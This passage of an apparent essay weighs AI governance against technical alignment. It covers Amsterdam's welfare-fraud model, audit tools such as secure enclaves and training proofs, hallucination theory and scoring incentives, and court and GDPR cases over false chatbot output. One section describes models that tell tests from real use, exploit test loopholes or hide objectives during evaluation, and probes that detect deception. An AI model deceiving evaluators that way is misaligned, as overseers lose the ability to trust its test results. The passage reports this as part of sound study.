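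Amsterdam's attempt to detect welfare fraud is harder to explain as an institutional failure. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes a five-year project in which the city hired consultants, audited its model and corrected an ethnic bias found in early tests. The city also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the plan. According to the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, the model was piloted from April to July 2023. It labelled applications as worth investigating or not, and an employee then checked the labels.

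In the pilot, the model was still biased and no more effective than the caseworkers it was supposed to replace. Careful governance had not produced a fair or useful model, so part of the problem was technical. Some critics would say the city should never have tried. But governance did limit the damage, because officials ran a trial, measured the results and, under growing political pressure, cancelled the project.

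### Reforming institutions as well as models

Institutions can matter this much and still need to change, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay published in November to launch a research organisation called STABL. They describe AI as transformative but expect its effects to depend more on the pace of human and organisational change than on advances in capability. They criticise the belief that superintelligence will sweep aside every organisational obstacle, a view they attribute to many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. They also criticise people who treat existing organisations as fixed. Slow clinical trials will limit what AI can achieve in medicine, for example, but Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to also ask how trials could be faster.

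Kapoor and colleagues regard alignment as one defence among many. They call resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand failures and attacks that nobody prevented, the most neglected. For example, a bank that telephones customers before large transfers gives them some protection against a fraudulent email, whichever model wrote it. Like Casper, they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they cannot rely on every developer to install good safeguards. They state their priorities but do not show that money spent on resilience would prevent more harm than money spent on alignment.

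### Does anyone think technical work is enough?

Several readers challenged Casper in the comments on his essay. One, who works mainly on technical alignment, objected that hardly anyone in the field believes a technical solution would be sufficient. The commenter wrote that practically every technical alignment researcher also talks about governance, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had left technical alignment for governance altogether. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (Critch, 2024) partly supports this objection. It argues that no technical field, including alignment, is certain to help humanity regardless of how people apply the work. But Critch, an AI researcher, describes the opposite belief as a myth that needs dispelling, so he evidently thought some of his colleagues held it.

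Casper replied that he was concerned with what people do, not what they say, and that much of the field acts as if technical work were enough. The commenter called this circular, because people employed to do technical research will naturally do it. That is a fair answer about individuals, but a field can neglect part of a problem even if none of its members would defend the neglect. Dobbe has better evidence of this than Casper. The International AI Safety Report defines the safety of an AI system as avoiding harmful outputs and concentrates on technical remedies, although it also acknowledges the need for a system safety approach.

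The same commenter's stronger objection was that alignment may be necessary even if it is not sufficient. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions, but that does not make inventing high-containment laboratories a waste of time. Some people should develop the precautions while others press laboratories to use them. Casper answered that he does not oppose alignment work but thinks leading companies and their allies give it more attention than its usefulness warrants. But he also said that existing alignment methods are more likely than not good enough already.

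Much of the case for moving effort away from alignment depends on that last claim, but the two conditions do not support it. They concern dangers that alignment would not remove, so they have no bearing on whether current methods work. The claim looks doubtful for the problems lawmakers took up. Amsterdam tried for years to remove the bias from its model and could not, and no developer can yet build a chatbot that never invents a rule. Casper was writing about catastrophes, so these cases do not refute him, but they limit how far his argument extends.

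Another commenter argued that the institutional challenge is temporary, because systems much smarter than people will solve most coordination problems within a few decades. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject a similar hope in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), denying that human-level AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". Robodebt is a reason to agree with them, because people had raised concerns about the scheme, and a cleverer adviser would have helped only if those in charge had listened.

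The strongest part of the case is the claim about measurement, that a model's error rate does not establish whether the people it affects are safe. The claim about priorities is much weaker because it depends on how much extra institutional work would achieve compared with extra technical work. In the hypothetical benefits office, checking flags before stopping payments protects 180 people, while halving the false flags protects 95. A worse model or better management could easily reverse that order.

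One can accept the whole case without thinking that the new laws and policies corrected the mistake. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, fears that activists will be left with little to enforce except a routine of audits and evaluations, while surveillance and the decline of workers' power continue. Dobbe has a related complaint about the AI Act. Its product safety standards deal mainly with technical measures, so he expects that authorities will need further interventions to make AI safe in use.

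## The case that rules and technical research need each other

Even if an error rate does not settle whether people are safe, lawmakers have to write rules that someone can check, and checking is often a technical problem. The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that no such evaluation exists for some risks. Such gaps support a third view, that governance raises its own technical questions and often fails until someone answers them. Research also depends on governance, because outsiders can study a closed model only if its developer gives them access or a law requires it to.

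The paper's many authors include both Neel Guha, who led the work on regulation's own alignment problem, and Stephen Casper. According to a note, authors do not necessarily endorse the whole paper, but people with quite different views of regulation evidently agree that the tools are missing.

### Technical work for governance

Reuel and colleagues define technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. They describe three uses for it. It can identify where governance is needed, as when someone who follows progress in video generation warns lawmakers about deepfakes. It can inform the choice between measures such as registration and disclosure. And it can provide the means to enforce a rule or comply with it.

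A consumer regulator could use a survey to find out whether refund chatbots invent rules often enough to need attention. It could then run a trial to find out whether a warning label protects customers better than a link to the written policy, and give inspectors an automated test for checking live chatbots.

The paper sorts its open problems by capacity (what people need to be able to do) and by target (the part of AI they need to do it to). The four targets are data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment. The last two of the six capacities apply to all four targets.

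| Capacity | What it involves | An open problem |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating systems and their effects on society | Telling whether a test has found most of a system's weaknesses |
| Access | Letting outsiders study models, data and usage records | Letting auditors examine a model while its weights stay secret |
| Verification | Checking a claim that someone has made about a system | Confirming which data a developer used in training |
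| Security | Keeping out unauthorised people and uses | Building models that resist harmful modification |
| Operationalization | Turning principles and legal duties into procedures | Translating a policy goal into a requirement engineers can follow, as Europe's harmonised standards are meant to do |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI develops and what it affects | Predicting future developments and their impacts |

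Assessment and verification are easy to confuse. An auditor who tries to find out what data a model was trained on is doing assessment, while one who checks a developer's claim to have used a particular dataset is doing verification.

### Testing a model without its weights

An auditor who tests a model through its ordinary interface has to show the developer the questions. The developer may then train on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make later scores mean little. The auditor could avoid this by running the model on her own computers, but few developers will hand over weights that were so expensive to produce. Many proposals for private audits protect the developer's weights but not the auditor's questions, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025).

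A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read, could protect both sides. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, so both sides can confirm that it is the software they agreed on.
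2. The developer uploads its weights and the auditor her questions, both in encrypted form.
3. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out secret passages if a program confirms that those passages use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the agreed results.

In a pilot published in November 2026, Google and the research institute AVERI used an enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The questions, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, came from a held-back set that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. An earlier 2024 test had used GPT-2, a small and outdated model, and five rows of data. As late as March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) said it was unknown whether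 enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. The pilot is an advance, but it needed only one graphics processor, and the largest models need many.

It also fell short of the full procedure. AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code because some of it was proprietary, but it accepted the arrangement. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its own service checked the chip's signature. A regulator that distrusted a developer would want someone else to check the signature. Trask and colleagues report that the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review, not computing cost. A law that gave auditors a right to such tests, with standard terms, might therefore help more than a faster chip.

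### Checking a claim about training

Many rules for advanced AI apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that enforcement relies on what developers report about themselves. Claims about training data are just as hard to check. Reuel and colleagues describe a 2023 method that required the developer to disclose its data, weights and code but could still miss small additions of harmful data.

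*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) has since introduced a cheaper and more sensitive method. Training consists of many small updates to a model's weights. The software records a fingerprint of the weights and data at each update, links the records so that nobody can quietly alter an earlier one, and replays a random 1% of the updates to check that they produce the recorded result. If a developer slips undeclared text into *k* updates, the chance that none of them is replayed is, in the simplest case, 0.99 to the power *k*. That is 99% for one update, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300, so spot checks are likely to catch sustained cheating but will usually miss a single falsified update.

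In experiments, the method almost always caught insertions large enough to corrupt a model, and it slowed the training of a two-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. However, the fast version assumes that developers cannot tamper with a disguised program running on their own machines, which is a lot to assume about a company with a strong reason to cheat.

Zero-knowledge proofs do not require that trust. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves mathematically that a stated computation on those weights gave a stated result. But these proofs are slow to generate. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At three minutes each, the proofs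 for 10,000 steps would occupy one processor for three weeks, while the training itself would take half an hour.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation needed to prove how a developer trained a model by proving how the model performs instead. The auditor decides what to measure, and then the developer commits to the model's weights. The auditor chooses the test text only after that, so the developer cannot tune the model to it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

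A safety regulator might well accept evaluations in place of facts about training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that facts about training are a poor way to establish what a model can do or whether it is safe, and that evaluations are more useful. But evaluations would not help a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained on her books.

A certificate is worth little if the company tests one model and sells another, a problem Reuel and colleagues also listed. In a design from *Attestable Audit* (2026), the server computes a fingerprint of the weights it has loaded, and outsiders can compare it with the fingerprint on the certificate. Proofs may also become a practical way to check that the two models are the same. Xia and colleagues cite a vendor that reports proving the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens (word fragments) per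 second.

Some rules don't need such inventions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that states could probably verify many international agreements on AI without speculative technology, and some with existing hardware. A duty to report serious incidents needs even less technology. The rules that fail without new research are mainly those that depend on facts only the developer can see.

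### Tests that cannot show an absence

Assessment has not kept pace with access and verification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. An enclave keeps the test questions secret, but that doesn't help much if the model can tell they are test questions.

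The difficulty is greatest when a law requires proof that something is absent. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test record as a model that has no such objective. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) therefore considers ordinary tests adequate for showing that bias stays within set limits, but not for ruling out deception. It reviews 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments and finds that the most demanding ones presume evidence that outside auditors cannot currently obtain.

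Some of that evidence might come from linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers needed the model's weights and internal activity, which auditors working under current rules do not get. This is probably the best example for the third view, because the method is promising but whether anyone can use it on a commercial model depends on law or the developer's goodwill. Still, Seth and Sankarapu think the study of models' internals is too immature to close the gap alone.

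### Which obstacles research can remove

Bengio and colleagues sort the obstacles to managing AI risk into four kinds. Research can fully remove only the first, gaps in scientific understanding. Developers cannot reliably predict what behaviour training will produce, explain a model's outputs or infer from test scores how the model will perform in use. Legislation can fund research on these problems, but it cannot produce the missing knowledge itself.

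Technical tools only partly solve the problem of information asymmetry. Developers know things about their data, internal tests and safety problems that outsiders mostly do not. Enclaves and proofs weaken one legitimate reason for secrecy, protecting valuable property. But Bengio and colleagues note that secrecy can also conceal the use of unlicensed material. A company with something to hide will not volunteer to use a tool that would reveal it, so in those cases the tool needs to be backed by a legal duty.

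Research can do less about market failures. It might make testing cheaper or help trace a harm to its source. But a company that delays a release for more tests can still lose customers to a less careful rival, and the harm from a fake intimate image falls on the victim rather than the developer. Rules that apply to all developers, or liability, could change those incentives.

The fourth kind concerns institutions. Legislation takes years, while models improve from month to month. Researchers can show that a rule is out of date. For instance, thresholds based on training computation may miss models that improve by using more computation when they answer. But someone with authority still has to amend the rule, and countries with different priorities have to agree on any rule that applies across borders.

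### Measuring hallucinations and making them rarer

The main weakness of the third view is that research that helps with compliance may differ from research that fixes the safety problems themselves. Reuel and colleagues say their field is "not aimed at directly improving the safety of AI systems", and they leave such work out unless it supports governance. Researchers could solve every problem on their list, and chatbots might still invent as many refund rules as before. Reuel and colleagues also deny that solving all of these problems would solve AI governance.

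Suppose a regulator requires the shop to report how often its chatbot makes up a rule, and the true rate is 2%. A test with 3,000 questions should find about 60 invented rules and measure the rate with a margin of error of roughly half a percentage point. With 30,000 questions, the margin shrinks to about 0.16 points. A researcher who automates the grading makes the larger test practical, and a cryptographer can then prove that the shop did not doctor the result. The regulator now has a precise and trustworthy figure, but the chatbot still misinforms as many customers as before, and reducing that number requires fixing the chatbot.

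Fixing a model still depends on measurement, because without it nobody can tell whether the fix works. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models fine-tuned to sound warm. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the errors included unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A developer who relied on the benchmarks would not have known that anything needed fixing. Better tests would have helped, but proof that the benchmark scores were genuine would not have distinguished the faulty models from the sound ones.

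So the objection applies to some of the research much more than to the rest. Probes and tests in real use can reveal faults the developer did not know about, which helps people trying to fix a model. Enclaves and proofs mostly let outsiders confirm what a developer could already find out. They could still lead to repairs indirectly, if buyers compared trustworthy scores or regulators penalised bad ones, but the papers on these tools do not test whether developers would respond by fixing their models.

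There is also some reason to expect the cheaper kind of research to prevail. Seth and Sankarapu argue that the rush to release products, competition between countries and convenience favour surface tests, and that once a law accepts such a test as evidence, later laws tend to copy it. They present this as a reasonable expectation, not a proven cause. If they are right, new legal duties could prompt a lot of research, little of which addresses the underlying fault.

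The wording of a duty affects what the shop will pay for. If the shop only has to report a test score, it has little reason to pay for anything beyond the test. If it has to reduce the number of customers its live chatbot misinforms, it needs to fix the chatbot. The regulator would then have to count how often the chatbot invents rules in real conversations, without exposing customers' private messages. Safe access to such records is another of the open problems that Reuel and colleagues list.

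## Hallucination: whether legal duties reach the cause

Nobody can yet comply with a duty never to state a falsehood, but a more modest duty might still give companies a reason to fix bad systems and users a reason to check what they read. Whether it could also address the cause depends partly on why models hallucinate. The most detailed account, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces hallucinations to the statistics of training and to the way developers score models afterwards. It was first published as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), and the version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment.

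### Writing is at least as hard as judging

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word. Errors in the training text can cause hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues show that a model would produce some false statements even if every training document were true.

Their proof compares two tasks. One is to write a text. The other is to judge whether a given text is valid, in a test where half the items are valid and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. A text counts as "judged valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's mistakes as a judge then set a minimum for its mistakes as a writer:

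error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- The misjudgement rate is the share of test items the model sorts wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of erroneous ones. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures poor calibration. It is the gap between the probability the model gives to all the texts it judges valid and the probability those texts have in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep δ small.

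The factor of two comes from how the test is built. Each possible error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it must write that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the error's share of the test. The model can also wrongly reject valid texts. A calibrated model must still assign the right total probability to the texts it rates as unlikely, and since few of these are valid, most of that probability goes to errors.

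For a question about someone's birthday, for example, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If a perfectly calibrated model misjudges 10% of the test items, at least about 19.5% of its replies about birthdays will be false.

### Facts that appear only once

Some misjudgements come from a model that is badly suited to the task, and a better design removes them. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the previous two. Such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the deciding word, "she" or "he", came earlier. If both sentences are equally common, the model gets at least half of them wrong.

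A better design does not help with arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. For these facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

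The result relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a sample appear only once, about a fifth of future items will probably be new. The model has therefore never seen the answer to about a fifth of the questions it will get. The proof, in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, uses the fact that the model would be the same if someone drew the birthdays it never saw at random after training, so it can only guess them.

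The exact bound is the share of once-seen facts minus δ, 2/364 (for birthdays) and an allowance for sampling error of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples the allowance is about 1.5 percentage points, so a share of 20% guarantees a hallucination rate of at least about 18%. With a million examples the allowance is almost 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%. The bound is therefore weak for small datasets. For large ones it can hardly be improved, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that hallucinates only slightly more than the bound requires.

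The shop's refund rule is like a fact that appears only once in the training data. Few documents mention it, while thousands of pages give the return periods of other shops, so it makes sense for the chatbot to fetch the policy page before it replies.

The theorem explains some hallucinations much better than others. As it predicts, models rarely get national capitals wrong, because these appear constantly in the training data. But books and articles are also mentioned many times, and models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues accept that facts seen only once in training do not account for this, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The same is probably true of court judgments, which later judgments and textbooks cite repeatedly.

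The theorem also does not prove that hallucination is unavoidable. It covers models that are well calibrated after pretraining, but developers train them further before release. A model can avoid a false answer by declining to answer, which is why OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

### Why models keep guessing

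Further training reduces hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models counteracts this reduction. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model's best answer to each of 1,000 questions has a 30% chance of being right, and a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer or an abstention earns none. If the model always answers, it scores about 300 points and makes about 700 false statements. If it always abstains, it scores zero, so guessing scores higher. Now suppose each wrong answer loses one point. Guessing then scores about 300 − 700 = −400, so abstaining scores higher.

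If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three points and 90% for nine. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so a model should answer however unlikely it is to be right.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench might score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it gave more than three times as many false answers.

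In their main experiment, run in February 2026, they tested whether scoring could discourage a developer from adopting a remedy that works. They added a simple check to four leading models: each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The first two columns of results below come from questions that did not mention scoring. For the last column, each question included a scoring rule equivalent to losing one point for an error. Arrows show the change from the model alone to the model with the check, and the counts of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

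| Model | Correct per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions | Points per 100 questions, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 14 → 17 |

The check greatly reduced wrong answers for three of the models, but it lowered accuracy for all four. A developer that competed on accuracy would have had a reason to leave it out. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score, and it did so at penalties of three and nine points as well. (It also did so with no penalty, but there the researchers changed the check so that the model chose the better of its two answers and did not abstain.)

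Stating the rule also affected the models' answers. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 18 points per 100 questions when the question mentioned the one-point penalty, and would have scored 5 under the same penalty when it did not. The models were still overconfident. At penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

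The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalise one useful remedy. Nobody retrained a model under different scoring, so the experiment doesn't show how much of today's hallucination results from such scores. SimpleQA is also a narrow test, and customers seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it replies.

### A problem of incentives

Kalai and colleagues say they are "reframing hallucination as an incentive problem". In the 2025 version, they called for a "socio-technical mitigation". They want the people who run the best-known tests to state in the questions a penalty for wrong answers. They prefer this to adding another hallucination test that developers would ignore.

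The mathematics of penalizing wrong answers is decades old. The obstacle is that developers, customers and journalists compare models by a score that rewards guessing, so the people who choose that score must change it. The problem is therefore not purely technical, but this fix is not governance in the usual sense either, because it involves no legal duty, no regulator and nobody who answers to the customer with the coat.

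Lawmakers could influence that choice. The AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems declare how accurate their systems are. If the technical standard let them report only the share of correct answers, the law would reinforce the incentive to guess. If it made them report wrong answers and abstentions separately, a system would get credit for abstaining instead of answering wrongly. But so far, courts and regulators have applied duties from older law to hallucinations, and those duties mostly fall on people who do not design tests.

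### Courts hold users and companies responsible

In July 2024 NIST supplemented its voluntary risk-management framework with AI 600-1, guidance on generative AI that lists "confabulation" among 12 risks. The guidance attributes the problem to the way generative models imitate statistical patterns in their training data, and it suggests that organisations check the sources and citations a system produces, before and after release. Like the framework, it sets no acceptable rate of error.

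Courts first imposed penalties for hallucinations on lawyers who relied on them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied that it was. In June 2023 the judge, Kevin Castel, fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the invented decisions after the court questioned them. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

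This duty does not depend on why the model invented the cases. It falls on someone who cannot repair the model but can look up six citations in a legal database within minutes. It makes sense to hold that person responsible, especially since databases are good at what Kalai and colleagues think neural networks do badly.

The penalties have not ended the practice. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court and tribunal decisions dealing with AI-invented material. It passed 500 entries before the end of 2025. Most were from that year, and many involved people without a lawyer. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, reasoning that fines and embarrassment were evidently not enough to deter others.

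We cannot tell from the count whether lawyers check more than they used to. Many more people were using chatbots to draft filings in 2025 than in 2023, and judges and opposing lawyers had learned to look for invented cases. Sanctions could therefore rise even if the average user had become much more careful.

A Canadian decision similar to the case of the coat held the company that deployed the chatbot responsible. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it told him he could apply for the discount after travelling. The airline's written policy did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt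 about C$812, including interest and fees. It saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

Moffatt's conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may not have run on a large language model, and the tribunal did not need to find out. This is a strength of the legal approach, because a customer can win without proving how a model works. It also means that engineers can learn nothing from the ruling, and that an airline, like the shop, can avoid another claim without fixing the model.

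Neither decision placed a duty on the developer of a model. European data protection law can do that.

### A right to correct one fact

The accuracy principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. People can also demand that an organisation correct false data about them.

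The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems tested this right on ChatGPT, which gave the wrong date for his birthday. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reported that he asked OpenAI to stop the chatbot from generating the wrong date and learned that this was impossible. His organisation, noyb, complained to the Austrian regulator in April 2024. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI said it could block data in response to certain prompts but could not correct the data.

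noyb's second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a much more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT about himself. It replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and received 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it included his home town and the correct number and sex of his children. noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model, and suggested a fine.

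The right to correction suits a database well. Schrems's birthday would occupy one cell, so a clerk could change it and every later query would return the new date. A language model has no such cell to change, because training spreads what it learns across billions of weights, each of which contributes to answers on many subjects.

There may not even be one false fact to correct. When Kalai and colleagues asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. It had no settled belief about the date; it was producing plausible dates because it had no good information. Correcting "3 July" would not have prevented "15 June". A developer who receives a request like Schrems's has several options, and each falls short in some way:

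- **Fine-tune the model on the right date.** This may fix the usual question but not every other wording of it. Kalai and colleagues also cite research in which fine-tuning on new information reduced hallucinations at first and later increased them.
- **Block the output.** A filter stops the false date from spreading, but it can also hide true information about a public figure. noyb argues that it does not satisfy the law either, because the GDPR also covers data that a company holds internally.
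- **Look the answer up.** ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks who a person is, and noyb acknowledges that it has stopped calling Holmen a murderer. This depends on the search finding good sources, and leaves the model's weights as they were.
- **Retrain the model.** noyb says that nobody can otherwise be sure that a false output is gone for good. But retraining is very expensive, and by the argument about once-seen facts a new model would still have to guess about anyone the data hardly mention.

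OpenAI described a mixture of these to the Garante, the Italian data protection authority. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the company said it tries to correct an error someone reports, for example by fine-tuning, and that if this is too difficult technically, it keeps the person's data out of ChatGPT's output.

A larger difficulty is that each person has to exercise the right separately. They must discover the false statement, complain and wait, and a successful complaint helps nobody else. The cause that Kalai and colleagues identify affects everyone whom the training data barely mention. Training a model to abstain when it has little information about someone would help all of them, including those who never learn what a chatbot has written about them.

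The accuracy principle could be more useful than the right to correction because it requires "every reasonable step", not just a reply to each complaint. A regulator could decide that a developer who knows how to make a model abstain, but does not do so, has failed to take a reasonable step. That would address the cause of hallucination without requiring developers to eliminate it. noyb's request for fine-tuning goes in this direction, although its stated aim of eliminating inaccurate results is more than any developer can promise.

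Even then, the GDPR would cover only some hallucinations, because it applies only to personal data. An invented refund rule, for example, is outside it. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), an analysis for privacy professionals, adds that a false statement about a person may count as personal data only if it appears factual rather than fictional.

### Three files in Dublin

No regulator has yet decided whether ChatGPT's false statements about people break the accuracy principle. Both complaints have gone to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because OpenAI has its European base in Dublin and the GDPR makes the regulator there responsible for cross-border cases. According to the log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2024), Schrems's complaint reached an Irish complaints unit in January 2025 and was still pending that December. noyb (2025) listed Holmen's complaint as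 pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing, with no new entry since June 2025.

A third case came from Italy, where the Garante temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023 and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. The fine was for an unreported data breach, the lack of an established legal basis for training, poor privacy information, missing age checks and an inadequate publicity campaign. It did not cover hallucination, although the Garante had also accused OpenAI of breaching the accuracy principle. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, explains that the Garante referred the accuracy question to the Irish regulator because it considered that breach to be still continuing in February 2024, when OpenAI's Irish company became its European base.

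In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the fine too. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland once OpenAI was established there, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes that the court examined only the first of OpenAI's ten objections. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

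Ireland's Data Protection Commission has given little public sign that accuracy is a priority. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, groups its observations on the technology under six headings: transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions. Accuracy has no heading of its own, though it may come up under one of the six.

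Pressure from regulators had some effect even without a final ruling. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the 2023 ban with a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age-verification system, all within weeks. These changes dealt with privacy and children. On accuracy, the Garante recorded that OpenAI had cited technical difficulties but had taken some partial measures to reduce false statements about people. Nobody has published figures on how well those measures worked.

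The Garante also wanted users to be told clearly how ChatGPT generates text and how unreliable it can be. OpenAI replied that it had shown warnings since launch. A warning may lead some users to check the output, but it does not make the model wrong less often, and noyb objects that a company cannot escape a duty of accuracy by admitting that its model is inaccurate.

### How often current models are wrong

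Models still differ greatly in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall released in October, covers business, law, health, software and other fields. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, rather than how often it is wrong overall.

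A model that answered 95 of 100 questions correctly, got four wrong and declined one would have a hallucination rate of 80%. A model that answered 10 correctly, got nine wrong and declined 81 would have a rate of 10%, although it gave more than twice as many false answers. The number of wrong answers per 100 questions is usually more informative for a customer or a regulator. Readers can calculate it from the published scores, because the test's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

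| Model | Correct per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Partial or declined per 100 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% |

The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon add up to 101 because of rounding. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the test, yet it gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. The ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 68 points to 59 with no penalty, but trails by 46 to 54 with a penalty of one point per wrong answer and by 2 to 45 with a penalty of three. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of 4%, so it cannot have given more than about four wrong answers per 100 questions.

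These rates do not predict how often users will see false statements. Artificial Analysis removed questions that most models had learned to answer, so the test is harder than ordinary use, and a chatbot that can search the web will avoid some of the errors. But the comparison shows that developers can now build a model that knows a great deal and still declines to answer many questions it would get wrong. It is therefore harder to argue now than in 2023 that developers could not comply with a duty to limit guessing.

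### Did legal duties make the difference?

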